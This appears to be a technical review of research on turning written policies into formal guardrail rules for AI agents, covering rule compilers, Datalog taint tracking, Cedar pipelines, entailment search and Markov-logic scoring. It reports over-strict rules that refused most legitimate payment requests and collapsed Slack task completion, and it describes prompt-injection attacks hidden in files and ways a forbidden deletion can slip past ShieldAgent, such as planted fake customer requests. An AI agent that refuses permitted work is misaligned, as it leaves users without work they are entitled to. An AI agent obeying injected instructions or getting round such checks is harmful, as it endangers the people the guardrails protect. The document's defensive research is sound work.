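Yu and colleagues also tested the effect of these checks by drawing a fresh pool of candidates, freezing it, and running the third pass on it with and without each check. Every rule could function with all checks on, but 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not with all of them off. A larger commercial model did not solve the problem. Six of its 91 airline candidates read an argument that the tool did not have. Another of its rules would have refused every call to all 14 tools because it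 required authentication, and the airline domain has no tool for authenticating anyone.

The checks test one rule at a time, so they miss deadlocks in which two rules each block the tool that would satisfy the other. Yu and colleagues built such a pair from their own vocabulary, and the gate loaded it without reporting an error.

### A rule that refused 47 of 49 payment requests

Under the telecom policy, the agent must check that a bill is overdue before sending the customer a payment request. During development, the compiler turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check because its condition and tool exist and the block can be lifted. A closed vocabulary limits how the model can express a condition, but the model can still produce the opposite of the right one.

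To catch such rules, Yu and colleagues replay conversations recorded without a gate and count how many calls each rule would have refused in runs where the agent completed its task. The payment rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition also guarded the tool that reactivates a phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The error was therefore in applying the condition to payment requests, and deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful restriction on reactivating lines.

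The system flags any pairing that refuses at least 90% of such calls. No airline or retail pairing reached that threshold. The closest was the rule requiring confirmation before a booking, which refused 5 of 6 calls. Most of the high refusal rates came from agents that made a second change after a single "yes" from the customer, and a live agent can respond to that refusal by asking the customer again.

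Replay of this kind can only find rules that are too strict. A rule that never fires refuses no legitimate calls, so it gets a perfect score. A 90% threshold also misses rules that are wrong in only some cases. For example, the clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that blocks every call to the flight-change tool on a basic economy booking. But the same tool also changes the cabin, and another clause allows a cabin upgrade if the flights stay the same. An audit found that the rule had refused permitted upgrades four times.

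Yu and colleagues also wrote a set of airline rules by hand as an independent standard. The handwritten rules blocked all 228 calls that the compiled rules blocked in recorded runs. The comparison did not reveal the error about cabin upgrades because the handwritten rule for basic economy had the same error.

### Fewer violations, and what they cost

The handwritten rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, also served to count violations. The counts cover only *writes*, meaning calls to tools that can change the database. When the gate is on, the calls it refuses never run, so they are not counted as writes.

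| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Writes that broke a rule | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The size of the fall depends on how one reads the confirmation clause. Yu and colleagues require a separate "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together, the rates without the gate drop to 36.8% and 13.6%, and those with it become 2.6% and 5.3%. The gate lowers the rates on either reading, though in retail the reduction shrinks from 4.5-fold to 2.6-fold.

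With the gate, the agent made a third as many writes on airline tasks and still completed more tasks, because a forbidden cancellation or booking change usually fails the task anyway. The gain on a single attempt could be due to chance, but the gain in tasks completed on every one of two, three or four attempts is statistically significant. The small loss on retail tasks is not statistically significant.

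The remaining retail violations illustrate a gap in coverage. Yu and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, review 160 writes. It disagreed with the handwritten rules about half the time, often because it misread facts or interpreted the confirmation clause differently. But it also exposed two omissions, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for itself. After the researchers added rules for both to their standard, the measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the standard now counted violations that the unchanged gate had no rules to catch.

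There may be more gaps like these, because the compiler produced candidates from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. If both the gate and the standard lack a clause, nobody enforces it or counts its violations. Outsiders can inspect the printed rules, but the compiler and the code that evaluates the predicates are proprietary.

Overly strict rules caused the most problems in a second benchmark, AgentDojo, which hides an attacker's instructions in the files and messages that an agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings and compiled each one.

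| Setting | Successful attacks, without and with gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The main rule in all four settings blocks actions whose target the user did not name, such as an unknown account or web address. In banking, the agent may also pay anyone in the account's transaction history. The rule suits payments because customers usually say whom they want to pay. But in Slack, people ask an agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send it to the team. The agent has to find the link by reading, as it would find an attacker's link, so the rule does not distinguish between them.

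An earlier version of the Slack rules had the opposite fault. The compiler had attached a ban on unknown recipients to tools that have no argument called "recipient". In the AgentDojo version of the gate, a ban whose argument is missing never fires. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 tests, all through tools with this mismatch. A new check replaced the condition with a broader one that reads any kind of target. Successful attacks fell to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

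In the travel setting, one compiled rule was weaker than the policy clause it came from. The policy allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the user had asked for that event. The rule checked only whether the user had asked for any change. One user had asked for an email, so the rule allowed an attacker's calendar event. Another compilation of the same policy had produced a stricter rule that would have blocked the event, so the attack's success depended partly on which compilation the researchers used.

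### Datalog rules and reading them back

FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, first appeared under the name PCAS, for "Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems". It expresses policies in Datalog and records a run as a graph, in which each message, tool call and tool result points to the later events that may depend on it. This allows rules about where information came from. For example, a policy may forbid the agent to send information outside the organisation if the message is influenced by untrusted input and carries sensitive data. The main rule in Datalog is:

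Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

The sign ":-" means "if", and the commas mean "and". Further rules define the last two conditions. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and secrets spread in the same way. Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document with a hidden instruction, opens a confidential file, and then tries to email an outsider. The email depends on both the document and the file, so the monitor blocks it, and would do so even if there were ten steps in between.

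A language model can translate the policy's prose into Datalog, but someone must check that the rules cover the whole policy and keep its meaning before anyone uses them. A program can help by searching for redundant rules, contradictions between rules that allow an action and rules that deny it, and the conditions that would block a given action. If a check fails, the translation may be wrong, or the policy itself may be ambiguous.

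The main rule above is easy to check because its three conditions match the three in the English sentence. Mistakes are more likely in the definitions it relies on. If the definition of untrusted input left out calendar invitations, an attacker could use one to steer the agent, and checking the main rule would not reveal the mistake.

*Back-translation* is one way to test faithfulness. A person or model translates each formal rule into plain English without seeing the policy, because anyone who knows what a rule is supposed to mean tends to read that meaning into it. Someone then compares the translation with the original sentence. ShieldAgent's reversed formula would translate to "if a user is authorised and has a legitimate need, that user must access the data", which clearly does not match "only authorised users can access personal data".

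Back-translation can miss two kinds of error. The translator relies on predicate names, so it describes a rule about *critical_file* as a rule about critical files, even if the underlying code checks only the file's folder. Back-translation also starts from the existing rules, so it can't reveal a missing one. To find missing rules, someone has to start from the policy and look for a rule for each requirement.

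Yu and colleagues point out that FORGE's developers do not report how many translation errors their checks found, so the evidence for the translated rules is indirect and comes from task results. On all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks of τ²-bench, with three commercial models, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail tasks. The share of tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts rose from 58.0% to 67.3% in airline and from 71.9% to 74.6% in retail. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier rise from 58% to 98%, but that result came from six selected tasks.

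The gains were concentrated where FORGE blocked at least one action. In those 33 combinations of airline task and model, success rose by 31.1 percentage points. The share of airline tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 34% to 62% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 76% to 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

FORGE's results on AgentDojo show that two formal policies can stop the same attacks almost equally well but differ greatly in how many ordinary tasks they let agents complete. The first policy forbids every consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content, and also restricts where confidential data may go. The second checks whether the user asked for the particular action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. Both ran alongside a simple defence that repeats the user's request to the agent, which on its own let 14.1% of attacks succeed. The attack success rate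 was 0.6% with the first policy and 0.9% with the second. Agents completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under the first policy and 62.5% under the second, compared with 83.7% with neither policy.

### Critics that send rules back

NOMOS repairs defective rules with fixed procedures, while the pipeline in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* returns them with comments to the model that wrote them. A program first derives a Cedar schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools. Gemini 3 Pro then writes candidate rules, and two critics examine them.

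The *hard critic* consists of Cedar's analysis tools, which detect syntax errors, names missing from the schema, rules that can never have an effect, and rules that contradict each other. The model gets up to three more attempts to fix these problems. The *soft critic* is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which compares the rules with the original text and scores them against a rubric. The hard critic's results are definite but cover only form, so the process relies on the soft critic to check that the rules are faithful to the text. The soft critic comes from the same family of models as the generator and may share its misreadings.

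The test used MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated patient records. Other researchers had written an 88-rule policy for it and coded 23 of the rules by hand. The new pipeline translated the whole policy, and its developers replayed recorded runs through the resulting Cedar rules. Among runs where the handcoded rules had been active and no violations of them remained, the Cedar rules still blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 adversarial ones. The paper interprets this as evidence that the generated rules cover more of the policy.

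A high block rate can also mean that the rules are too strict. Of the 300 ordinary runs, 86 included an attempt to write to a patient's record. The Cedar rules blocked 85 of these, and a gate that refused every write would have blocked only one more. The other 82 blocked runs contained no attempt to write, although the paper describes such runs as impossible to block. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before a write. A live agent could do both after a refusal, but a recording cannot show whether it would. Some of the blocks came from rules that Claude Opus 4.7 had copied from existing server code, so those blocks are not evidence of how well the pipeline translates prose.

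The NOMOS replay avoids part of this problem because it counts refusals only in runs where the agent completed its task. Replay results are hard to interpret without some indication of which actions were legitimate.

### Rules that err on the safe side

A rule that is slightly too strict has different consequences from one that is slightly too lax, and *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) treats the two separately. A formula is *sufficient* for the intent of a policy if everything that satisfies the formula also satisfies the intent, and *necessary* if everything that satisfies the intent also satisfies the formula. A perfect translation is both. ShieldAgent's reversed formula is not sufficient, because it accepts unauthorised access, and not necessary, because it rejects harmless inaction.

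Only a sufficient formula is safe to enforce, because any other formula allows some violations of the policy. A necessary formula is useful to people who rely on the policy, such as customers who want to know which protections it guarantees. Even a formula that rejects everything is sufficient, so the aim is to find the least strict formula that is still sufficient.

Acar and Goldweber's main example is the sentence "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model might offer four translations, and which one fits depends on the context. Suppose the service handles card payments on an open network, where no list of approved addresses can cover all legitimate traffic. It must also meet the card industry's security standard, which in this example requires proof that a client may make payments.

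| Every request must have ... | Sufficient here? | Necessary here? |
|---|---|---|
| mutual TLS (both sides identify themselves with certificates) and a signed token that authorises payments | yes | yes |
| mutual TLS and an approved network address | ruled out by the context | no |
| mutual TLS | no | yes |
| any valid credential | no | yes |

A solver, a program that can decide whether one formula follows from another, first orders the candidates in an *Entailment Graph*. Each of the first two candidates implies the third, and the third implies the fourth. The search for a formula to enforce then starts with the strictest candidates and moves to less strict ones as long as they remain sufficient.

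In the example, the search starts with mutual TLS plus a token and tests whether the token can be dropped. Dropping it would allow additional cases in which every request uses mutual TLS but some lack a token. The search prompts the language model to judge whether these cases would still count as authenticated under the card standard, not whether "mutual TLS" is a good translation of the sentence. The model answers no, and the search stops.

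When the search moves from a stricter formula u to a looser formula v, only the cases that v adds need to be checked. Every case that v allows satisfies either u or "v AND NOT u". The search has already accepted u as sufficient, so v is sufficient exactly when "v AND NOT u" is. A second search starts from the loosest candidate, moves towards stricter ones, and finds the strictest necessary formula. Here both searches end at the same candidate, so the sentence has only one meaning in this context.

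In another context, the company requires two independent layers of authentication. Mutual TLS with either a token or an approved address is sufficient, but the second search finds only mutual TLS to be necessary. Whoever wrote the policy would have to clarify whether the second layer must be a token or an approved address, or could be something else. The model may be wrong that mutual TLS is necessary, since a token plus an approved address would also be two layers. If it is wrong, customers would be relying on a protection that the policy does not promise, but the formula to enforce would still be safe.

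Acar and Goldweber prove that the search always selects a sufficient formula if the model's judgments are *sound*, meaning that it never approves a step it should reject. This holds even if the candidates are poor, provided that the search also checks the candidates it starts from. If the model wrongly rejects a step, the result is only stricter than necessary. The proof cannot establish that a particular model is sound.

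The researchers tested the method on 64 safety requirements for Amazon's cloud services. For 44, all the model's candidates were logically equivalent, which left 20 for comparison. The researchers deployed both compliant and non-compliant configurations to find out what each requirement really allowed.

| How the formula was chosen | Matches the expert's choice | Safe but stricter | Unsafe | No formula |
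|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment Graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest group of equivalent candidates | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Model picks the candidate most consistent with the rest | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Model judges each candidate separately, without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last row used the same model as the first, so the advantage came from asking smaller questions in a fixed order. The requirement that all methods of a web interface must have logging enabled shows why majority voting fails. Four of ten candidates read this as "if there are methods, they have logging", which is true of an interface with no methods configured. Three candidates required at least one method, with logging on all of them. Amazon's service treats an interface with no logging configured as a violation, so the more popular reading was unsafe.

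For a larger test, Acar and Goldweber added altered versions of the requirements and obtained 152 statements with competing translations. A model flagged 13 of the method's selections as suspicious, and the researchers examined those by hand. In three cases, the language model had wrongly approved a step. In two of them, it accepted "enabled" for the same encryption setting, although the service recognises only "ENABLED". In the third, it treated the remark "(Node.js and Python only)" as a limit on where the rule applies, so the chosen formula accepted forbidden configurations in other programming languages.

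In the other ten cases, none of the candidates was sufficient. The method should have reported this, but the implementation does not check its starting candidates, and it returned a formula that was too weak. The researchers give a safety rate of 98.0% if these cases count as abstentions. The rate for the formulas actually returned is 91.4%, which is more relevant to anyone who would have enforced them. Both figures are upper limits, because nobody examined the selections that the model did not flag, and the researchers consider that model a lenient judge.

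To measure soundness directly in the 20-case study, a solver also rechecked the 30 steps that the model had approved. It confirmed 22, found one wrong, and could not decide seven because the relevant facts existed only in prose. The wrong approval did not affect the final choice. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the candidates, judged the steps and flagged the suspicious results, so a misreading could pass through all three stages unnoticed. The requirements also concern cloud configurations, for which Amazon publishes an exact list of settings and permitted values. An agent's policy seldom has such a list, and a solver cannot compare two translations of "legitimate need" until someone has defined the term.

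## How a Markov logic network weighs rules and judges an action

No check catches every mistake in extracted rules, so ShieldAgent weighs its rules in a *Markov logic network* (MLN) instead of treating them all as absolute. *Markov logic networks* (Richardson and Domingos, 2006) defines an MLN as a set of logical formulas, each paired with a number.

### How weights become probabilities

In ordinary logic, a world that breaks a single formula is impossible. In an MLN it is only less probable. The probability of a world x is:

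P(x) = exp(w₁n₁(x) + w₂n₂(x) + …) / Z

Here wᵢ is the weight of formula i, and nᵢ(x) is the number of cases in which that formula is true in world x. A formula about all files, for instance, has one case per file. ShieldAgent's printed predicates don't refer to particular files, so each rule has only one case, and the exponent is the summed weight of the rules that the world satisfies. Wrongly deleting a thousand files in one action therefore counts as one violation of the deletion rule, the same as wrongly deleting one file. The *normaliser* Z is the sum of the exponentials over all worlds. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

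Suppose the GitLab deletion rule is the only formula and has a weight of 2. Seven of the eight worlds satisfy it, and each gets exp(2) = 7.39 before normalising. The eighth world, in which an unauthorised user's agent deletes confidential data, gets exp(0) = 1. Z is 7 × 7.39 + 1 = 52.7, so each permitted world has a probability of 14.0% and the forbidden one has 1.9%.

Once the guardrail has established that the data is confidential and the user is not authorised, only two worlds remain, and the one with the deletion has a probability of 1 / (1 + 7.39), or 12%. That probability would be 50% with a weight of 0 and 0.7% with a weight of 5, and it approaches zero as the weight approaches infinity. Richardson and Domingos prove that an MLN becomes ordinary logic if all weights go to infinity together and the formulas don't contradict one another. A negative weight on a formula has the same effect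 as a positive weight of the same size on its negation.

The 12% is the weight of 2 expressed as a probability. It does not estimate the chance that the deletion does harm or how often agents delete such files.

To test MLNs, Richardson and Domingos asked four volunteers to describe a university department in logic, and got 96 formulas that contradicted one another. Ordinary logic is useless here because anything follows from a contradiction, but an MLN still gives sensible probabilities. A policy handbook that several departments wrote over several years may well contradict itself too.

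However, the volunteers' formulas described what is usually true, for example that a student has at most one adviser. Richardson and Domingos recommend setting weights by writing down how often each formula should hold and treating those numbers as observed frequencies. That advice doesn't work for policy rules. If half the staff ignore a rule about confidential files, a network trained on their behaviour would give the rule almost no weight, even though they must still follow it. The weights of policy rules must therefore come from some judgement about which actions are acceptable.

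### Category scores and probabilistic circuits

Kang and Li (2025) applied MLNs to text filters in *R2-Guard*, and much of ShieldAgent's design comes from that work. Existing filter models score a message separately for categories such as self-harm, violence and sexual content. R2-Guard takes these scores, along with a general "unsafe" score, and connects them with 52 weighted rules. Thirty-five are *direct* rules, such as "self-harm IMPLIES unsafe", and the other 17 are *indirect* rules that link categories to one another, such as "self-harm instructions IMPLIES self-harm".

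R2-Guard gives each world, or combination of categories, a score. The score is the probability of that combination according to the filter models, multiplied by the exponential of the summed weights of the rules that the combination satisfies. The probability that the message is unsafe is the total score of the worlds where "unsafe" is true, divided by the total score of all worlds.

For example, suppose a filter scores a message 0.6 for self-harm and 0.5 for unsafe, and the only rule is "self-harm IMPLIES unsafe" with a weight of 2.

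| self-harm | unsafe | From the scores | From the rule | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 7.39 | 2.22 |
| true | false | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| false | true | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 7.39 | 1.48 |
| false | false | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 7.39 | 1.48 |

The two worlds in which the message is unsafe account for 3.69 of the total of 5.47, so the probability that it is unsafe rises from 0.5 to 0.68. In one of Kang and Li's examples, three category scores between 0.32 and 0.45 and a general score of 0.48 combine to give a probability of 0.63.

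The indirect rules accounted for most of the improvement. Kang and Li measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect filter. Taking the highest category score gave an average of 0.833 on six collections of messages. The direct rules alone raised this to 0.841, and adding the indirect rules raised it to 0.882.

An MLN over many categories is slow, because the number of worlds doubles with each additional category. With 20 categories and the variable "unsafe", there are 2²¹ worlds, or about two million. Kang and Li therefore also use a *probabilistic circuit*, a model that breaks a large probability calculation into small linked ones. They sort related categories into groups, calculate within one group at a time, and carry the updated probability of "unsafe" to the next group. Four groups of five categories require 4 × 2⁶ = 256 worlds. This method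 leaves out interactions between categories in different groups, but these are mostly weak. The circuit was as accurate as the full MLN and cut the time for this step from 0.112 to 0.006 seconds per message.

ShieldAgent's rule circuits use the same idea, but they save time mostly by reducing the number of facts to look up. Once every state predicate has a value, only two worlds are left to compare, and the arithmetic takes almost no time.

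### Traffic rules against the driver's own proposal

*SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses an MLN to check actions rather than text. A language model that can process video proposes what a car should do next, and an object detector reports traffic lights and signs. The MLN then finds the most probable action given these facts. If that action differs from the proposal, SafeAuto overrides the model and asks it to continue from the corrected action.

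GPT-4o extracted the traffic rules from the California Driver Handbook, with a prompt to keep obligations and prohibitions and ignore sentences that only say what a driver "may" do. That instruction guards against the mistake in ShieldAgent's prompt, which turns a permission into an implication.

But the network also contains formulas that support an action. For BDD-X, a collection of driving videos, it has 35 formulas. Only ten concern lights and signs, and nine involve the car's recent motion. The remaining 16, one for each possible action, have the form "the model proposes to accelerate IMPLIES accelerate", so they count in favour of whatever the model has proposed.

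Suppose the detector reports a "slow" sign, for which the rule is "do not accelerate", and the model proposes to accelerate. If the car was already keeping its speed, the formula about recent motion holds whether the car accelerates or keeps going, so it does not affect the outcome. The car then accelerates if the formula backing the model's proposal has a higher weight than the rule about the sign.

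Removing these supporting formulas would make the MLN less accurate. Without the predicates for the model's proposal, the share of actions that matched the recorded ones fell from 92% to 50%, because signs and recent motion alone seldom determine what a driver should do. With them, the MLN reduced the share of proposed actions that broke a traffic rule from 5.9% to 4.5% on one dataset and from 1.03% to 0.75% on another. Misread signs and outweighed rules could both explain the remaining violations, and Zhang and colleagues do not separate the two.

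The rule with the highest weight in the BDD-X network concerns solid red lights. As printed, it forbids accelerating, passing on the left and yielding, so a car that keeps driving through the red light satisfies it, and raising the rule's weight would not change that.

### ShieldAgent's comparison of two worlds

ShieldAgent has to decide whether one proposed action may go ahead, so it doesn't search for the best action. It looks up the circuit for the action, sets every state predicate to true or false, and gives the world in which the agent acts this probability:

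P(action) = exp(summed weight of the circuit's rules that hold in this world) / Z

Chen and colleagues could have set a minimum for this number, but they argue that the probability of a single world is unstable and that a fixed minimum may cause many false alarms. Their *relative safety condition* therefore compares the world with the action to the world without it, with all other predicates unchanged. The action counts as safe if

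P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

where the operator chooses the threshold ε. The idea comes from control theory, where a *control barrier* condition keeps a machine within a safe region by limiting how far a measure of safety may fall. Chen and colleagues allow the difference to be slightly negative, within a tolerance, and recommend a higher ε where safety is more critical. They do not report the value they used in their experiments.

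This method compares two versions of the same step and, unlike a barrier condition on a moving machine, keeps no running total. If the tolerance allows one small violation, it allows the same violation at each of the next hundred steps, unless a predicate records what the agent has already done.

The condition has a much simpler form if the two worlds are normalised against each other, which is the natural reading once the state predicates are fixed. Let S₁ be the summed weight of the rules that hold with the action, S₀ the summed weight of those that hold without it, and D = S₁ − S₀. Z is then exp(S₁) + exp(S₀), and

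P(action) − P(no action) = (exp(S₁) − exp(S₀)) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₀))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp((S₁ + S₀)/2) gives

(exp(D/2) − exp(−D/2)) / (exp(D/2) + exp(−D/2)) = tanh(D/2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is zero at zero, rises steadily, and stays between −1 and 1. A rule that holds in both worlds adds the same weight to S₁ and S₀, and a rule that fails in both adds nothing to either, so neither affects D. D is therefore the total weight of the rules satisfied only if the agent acts, minus the total weight of the rules satisfied only if it does not.

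This result and the ones below follow from the published equations. ShieldAgent's code may differ from them.

### The deletion example with numbers

An agent proposes to delete confidential data for a user who is not authorised. The GitLab prohibition has a weight of 2 and is satisfied only if the agent does not delete the data, so D is −2. The probability of deleting minus the probability of not deleting is tanh(−1) = −0.76. ShieldAgent blocks the deletion unless the operator has set a threshold below −0.76.

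Suppose the handbook also says that support staff can delete data at a customer's request, and the language model has translated this as "customer_request IMPLIES delete". If a customer makes such a request, this formula holds only if the agent deletes the data. With a weight of 3 for this formula, D = 3 − 2 = 1, and the difference becomes tanh(0.5) = +0.46. The deletion passes, although the user is still not authorised and the prohibition has not changed.

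A low weight can have the same result without any permission. If the prohibition is the only relevant rule and has a weight of 0.1, the difference is tanh(−0.05) = −0.05. The deletion passes if ε is −0.1.

| Relevant rules | D | P(delete) | P(do not delete) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition, weight 2 | −2 | 12% | 88% | −0.76 |
| Prohibition, weight 2; permission, weight 3 | +1 | 73% | 27% | +0.46 |
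| Prohibition, weight 0.1 | −0.1 | 47.5% | 52.5% | −0.05 |

ShieldAgent also checks each rule separately and lists the ones the action breaks. The final label, however, depends only on the comparison with ε. In the second row, ShieldAgent could therefore list the prohibition as violated and still label the deletion safe, and an operator who logs only the label would miss the violation.

Solving the condition for D shows that the action passes if D is at least ln((1 + ε) / (1 − ε)). For ε = −0.1 this threshold is −0.20, so an agent may break rules with a total weight of up to 0.20 when nothing counts in favour of the action. For ε = −0.5 the allowance is 1.10. These allowances mean little to an operator who doesn't know the weights, and retraining the weights changes which actions the same ε allows.

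### Policies that contain only prohibitions

All three sample rules that Chen and colleagues print have the form "condition IMPLIES NOT action". An agent that does nothing satisfies every rule of this form. If all the relevant rules are prohibitions with positive weights, D equals minus the total weight of the rules the action breaks, so it cannot rise above zero.

The highest possible difference is then 0, for an action that breaks no rule. The advice to raise ε where safety is critical therefore causes a problem once ε is above 0, because the guardrail then blocks every action, including opening a public web page. A positive threshold makes sense only if some rules favour the action, such as a duty to erase data when its owner asks.

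When ε is zero, the guardrail blocks any action that breaks a rule, however small the rule's weight. It then acts as a deterministic gate, so training the weights makes no difference as long as they stay positive. The size of a weight matters when ε is negative or when other rules favour the action. Soft rules are useful under these conditions, but a violation can also pass.

A prohibition with a negative weight is worse than one with no weight. If training gives the deletion rule a weight of −1, breaking the rule raises D to +1, and the guardrail gives the unauthorised deletion a difference of +0.46, the same as if a permission had outweighed the prohibition. The published training procedure does not force weights to stay above zero.

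### Physical rules cancel out

When the state predicates are fixed, a physical rule such as "private IMPLIES red data" has the same truth value in both worlds, so it doesn't affect D, whatever its weight. If a tool wrongly reports that a file is private but not red, the rule is false with or without the deletion, and the verdict is the same as if the rule did not exist.

That is hard to reconcile with the purpose Chen and colleagues give for these rules, which is to make the guardrail robust when it assigns a predicate the wrong value. R2-Guard's indirect rules do help, because R2-Guard sums over worlds in which each category is true or false instead of fixing the categories in advance. A rule linking two categories can therefore shift probability from one to the other. ShieldAgent would have to do something similar with its facts, or look them up again when a rule fails.

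### If the normaliser covers every world

Chen and colleagues write their formula as a probability *given* the values of the state predicates, which supports the comparison of only two worlds. But they also describe a distribution over all possible assignments and call Z a constant. If Z covers all worlds in the circuit, the difference becomes

tanh(D/2) × (combined probability of the two worlds)

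The sign stays the same, so the verdict doesn't change when ε = 0. With any other threshold, the verdict can depend on predicates unrelated to the action.

With three predicates and a prohibition of weight 2, Z is 52.7, as before, and the difference for the unauthorised deletion is (1 − 7.39) / 52.7 = −0.12, so a guardrail with ε = −0.1 blocks the deletion. Adding one state predicate that appears in no relevant rule, such as whether the project has a logo, doubles the number of worlds and halves the difference to −0.06, so the deletion passes. With ten such predicates, the difference is about −0.0001.

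Even an infinite weight would not bring the difference down to −0.1. In the version with four predicates, 14 of the 16 worlds satisfy the prohibition and would share the probability equally, so the difference would be −1/14, or about −0.07.

Physical rules no longer cancel under this reading. If the facts break one, both worlds become less probable and the difference between them moves closer to zero. With a negative ε, contradictory facts would therefore make it easier for a forbidden action to pass. A system built on these equations should compare only the two worlds or leave ε at zero.

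### How ShieldAgent learns the weights

ShieldAgent starts with random weights and adjusts them using examples of actions labelled safe (y = 1) or unsafe (y = −1). The training procedure reduces the average of this *hinge loss*:

max(0, −y × (P(action) − P(no action)))

An example has no loss if the difference D has the right sign. In the deletion example with the mistaken permission, the label is unsafe but D is +0.46, so the loss is 0.46. Training raises the weight of the prohibition and lowers the weight of the permission by the same amount, repeating this until D is no longer positive. With enough such examples, training can partly correct the effects of a bad translation.

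However, the loss falls to zero as soon as the difference has the right sign. The usual hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × score), also penalises correct answers that are too close to the boundary. ShieldAgent's version has no such margin, so an unsafe deletion with a difference of −0.05 adds no loss. If the operator then sets ε to −0.1, that deletion passes. The loss in effect trains the guardrail for a threshold of zero, whatever threshold the operator later chooses.

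Without a margin, the loss also has a trivial solution. If all weights are zero, the two worlds are equally probable in every example, so the loss is zero whatever the labels are. A guardrail can therefore reach the lowest possible loss without having learned anything.

Training can drift towards this solution. Suppose a single prohibition has a positive weight and 100 training examples break it, 99 labelled unsafe and one labelled safe by mistake. The 99 correctly labelled examples have no loss, so they don't affect the weight, but each update from the mislabelled one reduces it. The 99 push the weight back up only if it falls below zero. A limit on the number of training rounds may stop training before then, but the final weight then depends on where it started and how long training ran.

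Learning a rule's weight also requires relevant examples. If no training action breaks a prohibition, the prohibition holds in both worlds every time and its weight keeps its random starting value. This is most likely to happen with rules against rare and serious acts, since a realistic set of recordings contains few such acts.

Chen and colleagues also allow training on simulated data, following the *pseudo-learning* method of R2-Guard. In R2-Guard, Kang and Li draw random category scores and discard combinations that contradict an indirect rule, such as a high score for self-harm instructions with a low one for self-harm. They label each remaining combination unsafe if any category scores above 0.5. This method needs no human labels and worked better than giving every rule a weight of 1, although training on real messages worked better still. But it assumes the rules are correct when generating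 the data, so it cannot reveal that a rule is wrong. A designer who wants to use weights because some extracted rules may be wrong needs labels from another source.

### The case for soft rules

Chen and colleagues expect absolute rules to cause false alarms, and these are most likely when many rules apply at once. Suppose 30 rules apply to a harmless action, and each independently has a 1% chance of flagging it. If any single flag blocks the action, the guardrail blocks 26% of such actions. With weights and a slightly negative threshold, one flag from an unreliable rule would not block an action, but several weak flags together still could. For example, breaking five rules with a weight of 0.5 each gives a difference of −0.85.

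In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the method closest to absolute rules had GPT-4o check every rule in turn and flagged a trajectory if it found any violation. Its false positive rate was 18.1% in the tests built on attacks against the agent itself and 15.0% in those using attacks through web pages, compared with 5.6% and 4.0% for ShieldAgent. The weights are not the only difference between the two methods, because ShieldAgent also has tools for establishing the facts and checks only the rules for the proposed action. A third method, which gave GPT-4o the whole policy and asked for a verdict, used no weights and had rates of 7.6% and 6.6%. The paper has no test of ShieldAgent with absolute weights, which would have shown how much the soft weights contribute.

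In a test of R2-Guard, Kang and Li gave all rules the same fixed weight and measured performance on one collection of messages.

| Weight of every rule | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.854 |
| 3 | 0.897 |
| 5 | 0.922 |
| 10 | 0.931 |
| 100 | 0.925 |
| 1,000 | 0.928 |
| Learned from simulated data (average 5.57) | 0.927 |

A weight of 1,000 makes a rule practically absolute, and it worked as well as the learned weights. Kang and Li attribute this to including only rules that are really useful. The category scores in R2-Guard are also still probabilities, so its output remains gradual even when the rules are rigid. Soft weights therefore seem to add little when the rules are right. Rules that a language model extracts from a handbook may not be right, so the result doesn't show whether soft weights help ShieldAgent.

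### How a real prohibition can lose

The main objection to learned weights is that they let reasons for an action outweigh a prohibition, which most policy prohibitions do not allow. For example, a customer's request, an urgent deadline and a manager's approval of the project do not together authorise deleting a confidential file. But in the weighted sum, if each of these reasons is a formula with a weight of 1, together they outweigh a prohibition with a weight of 2.

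Some of these formulas may be real duties. Data protection law can require an organisation to erase personal data on request, and a rule to that effect should count in favour of deletion. Other formulas may be permissions that the language model mistakenly turned into implications. D is the same in both cases. An attacker who makes the condition of such a formula appear true, for instance by planting a fake customer request, can also change the verdict without altering the prohibition.

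Duplicate rules distort the sum further. If the extraction step produces the same permission twice and the later merging step misses the duplicate, the permission counts double. A duplicated prohibition also counts double, which makes the verdict stricter than anyone intended.

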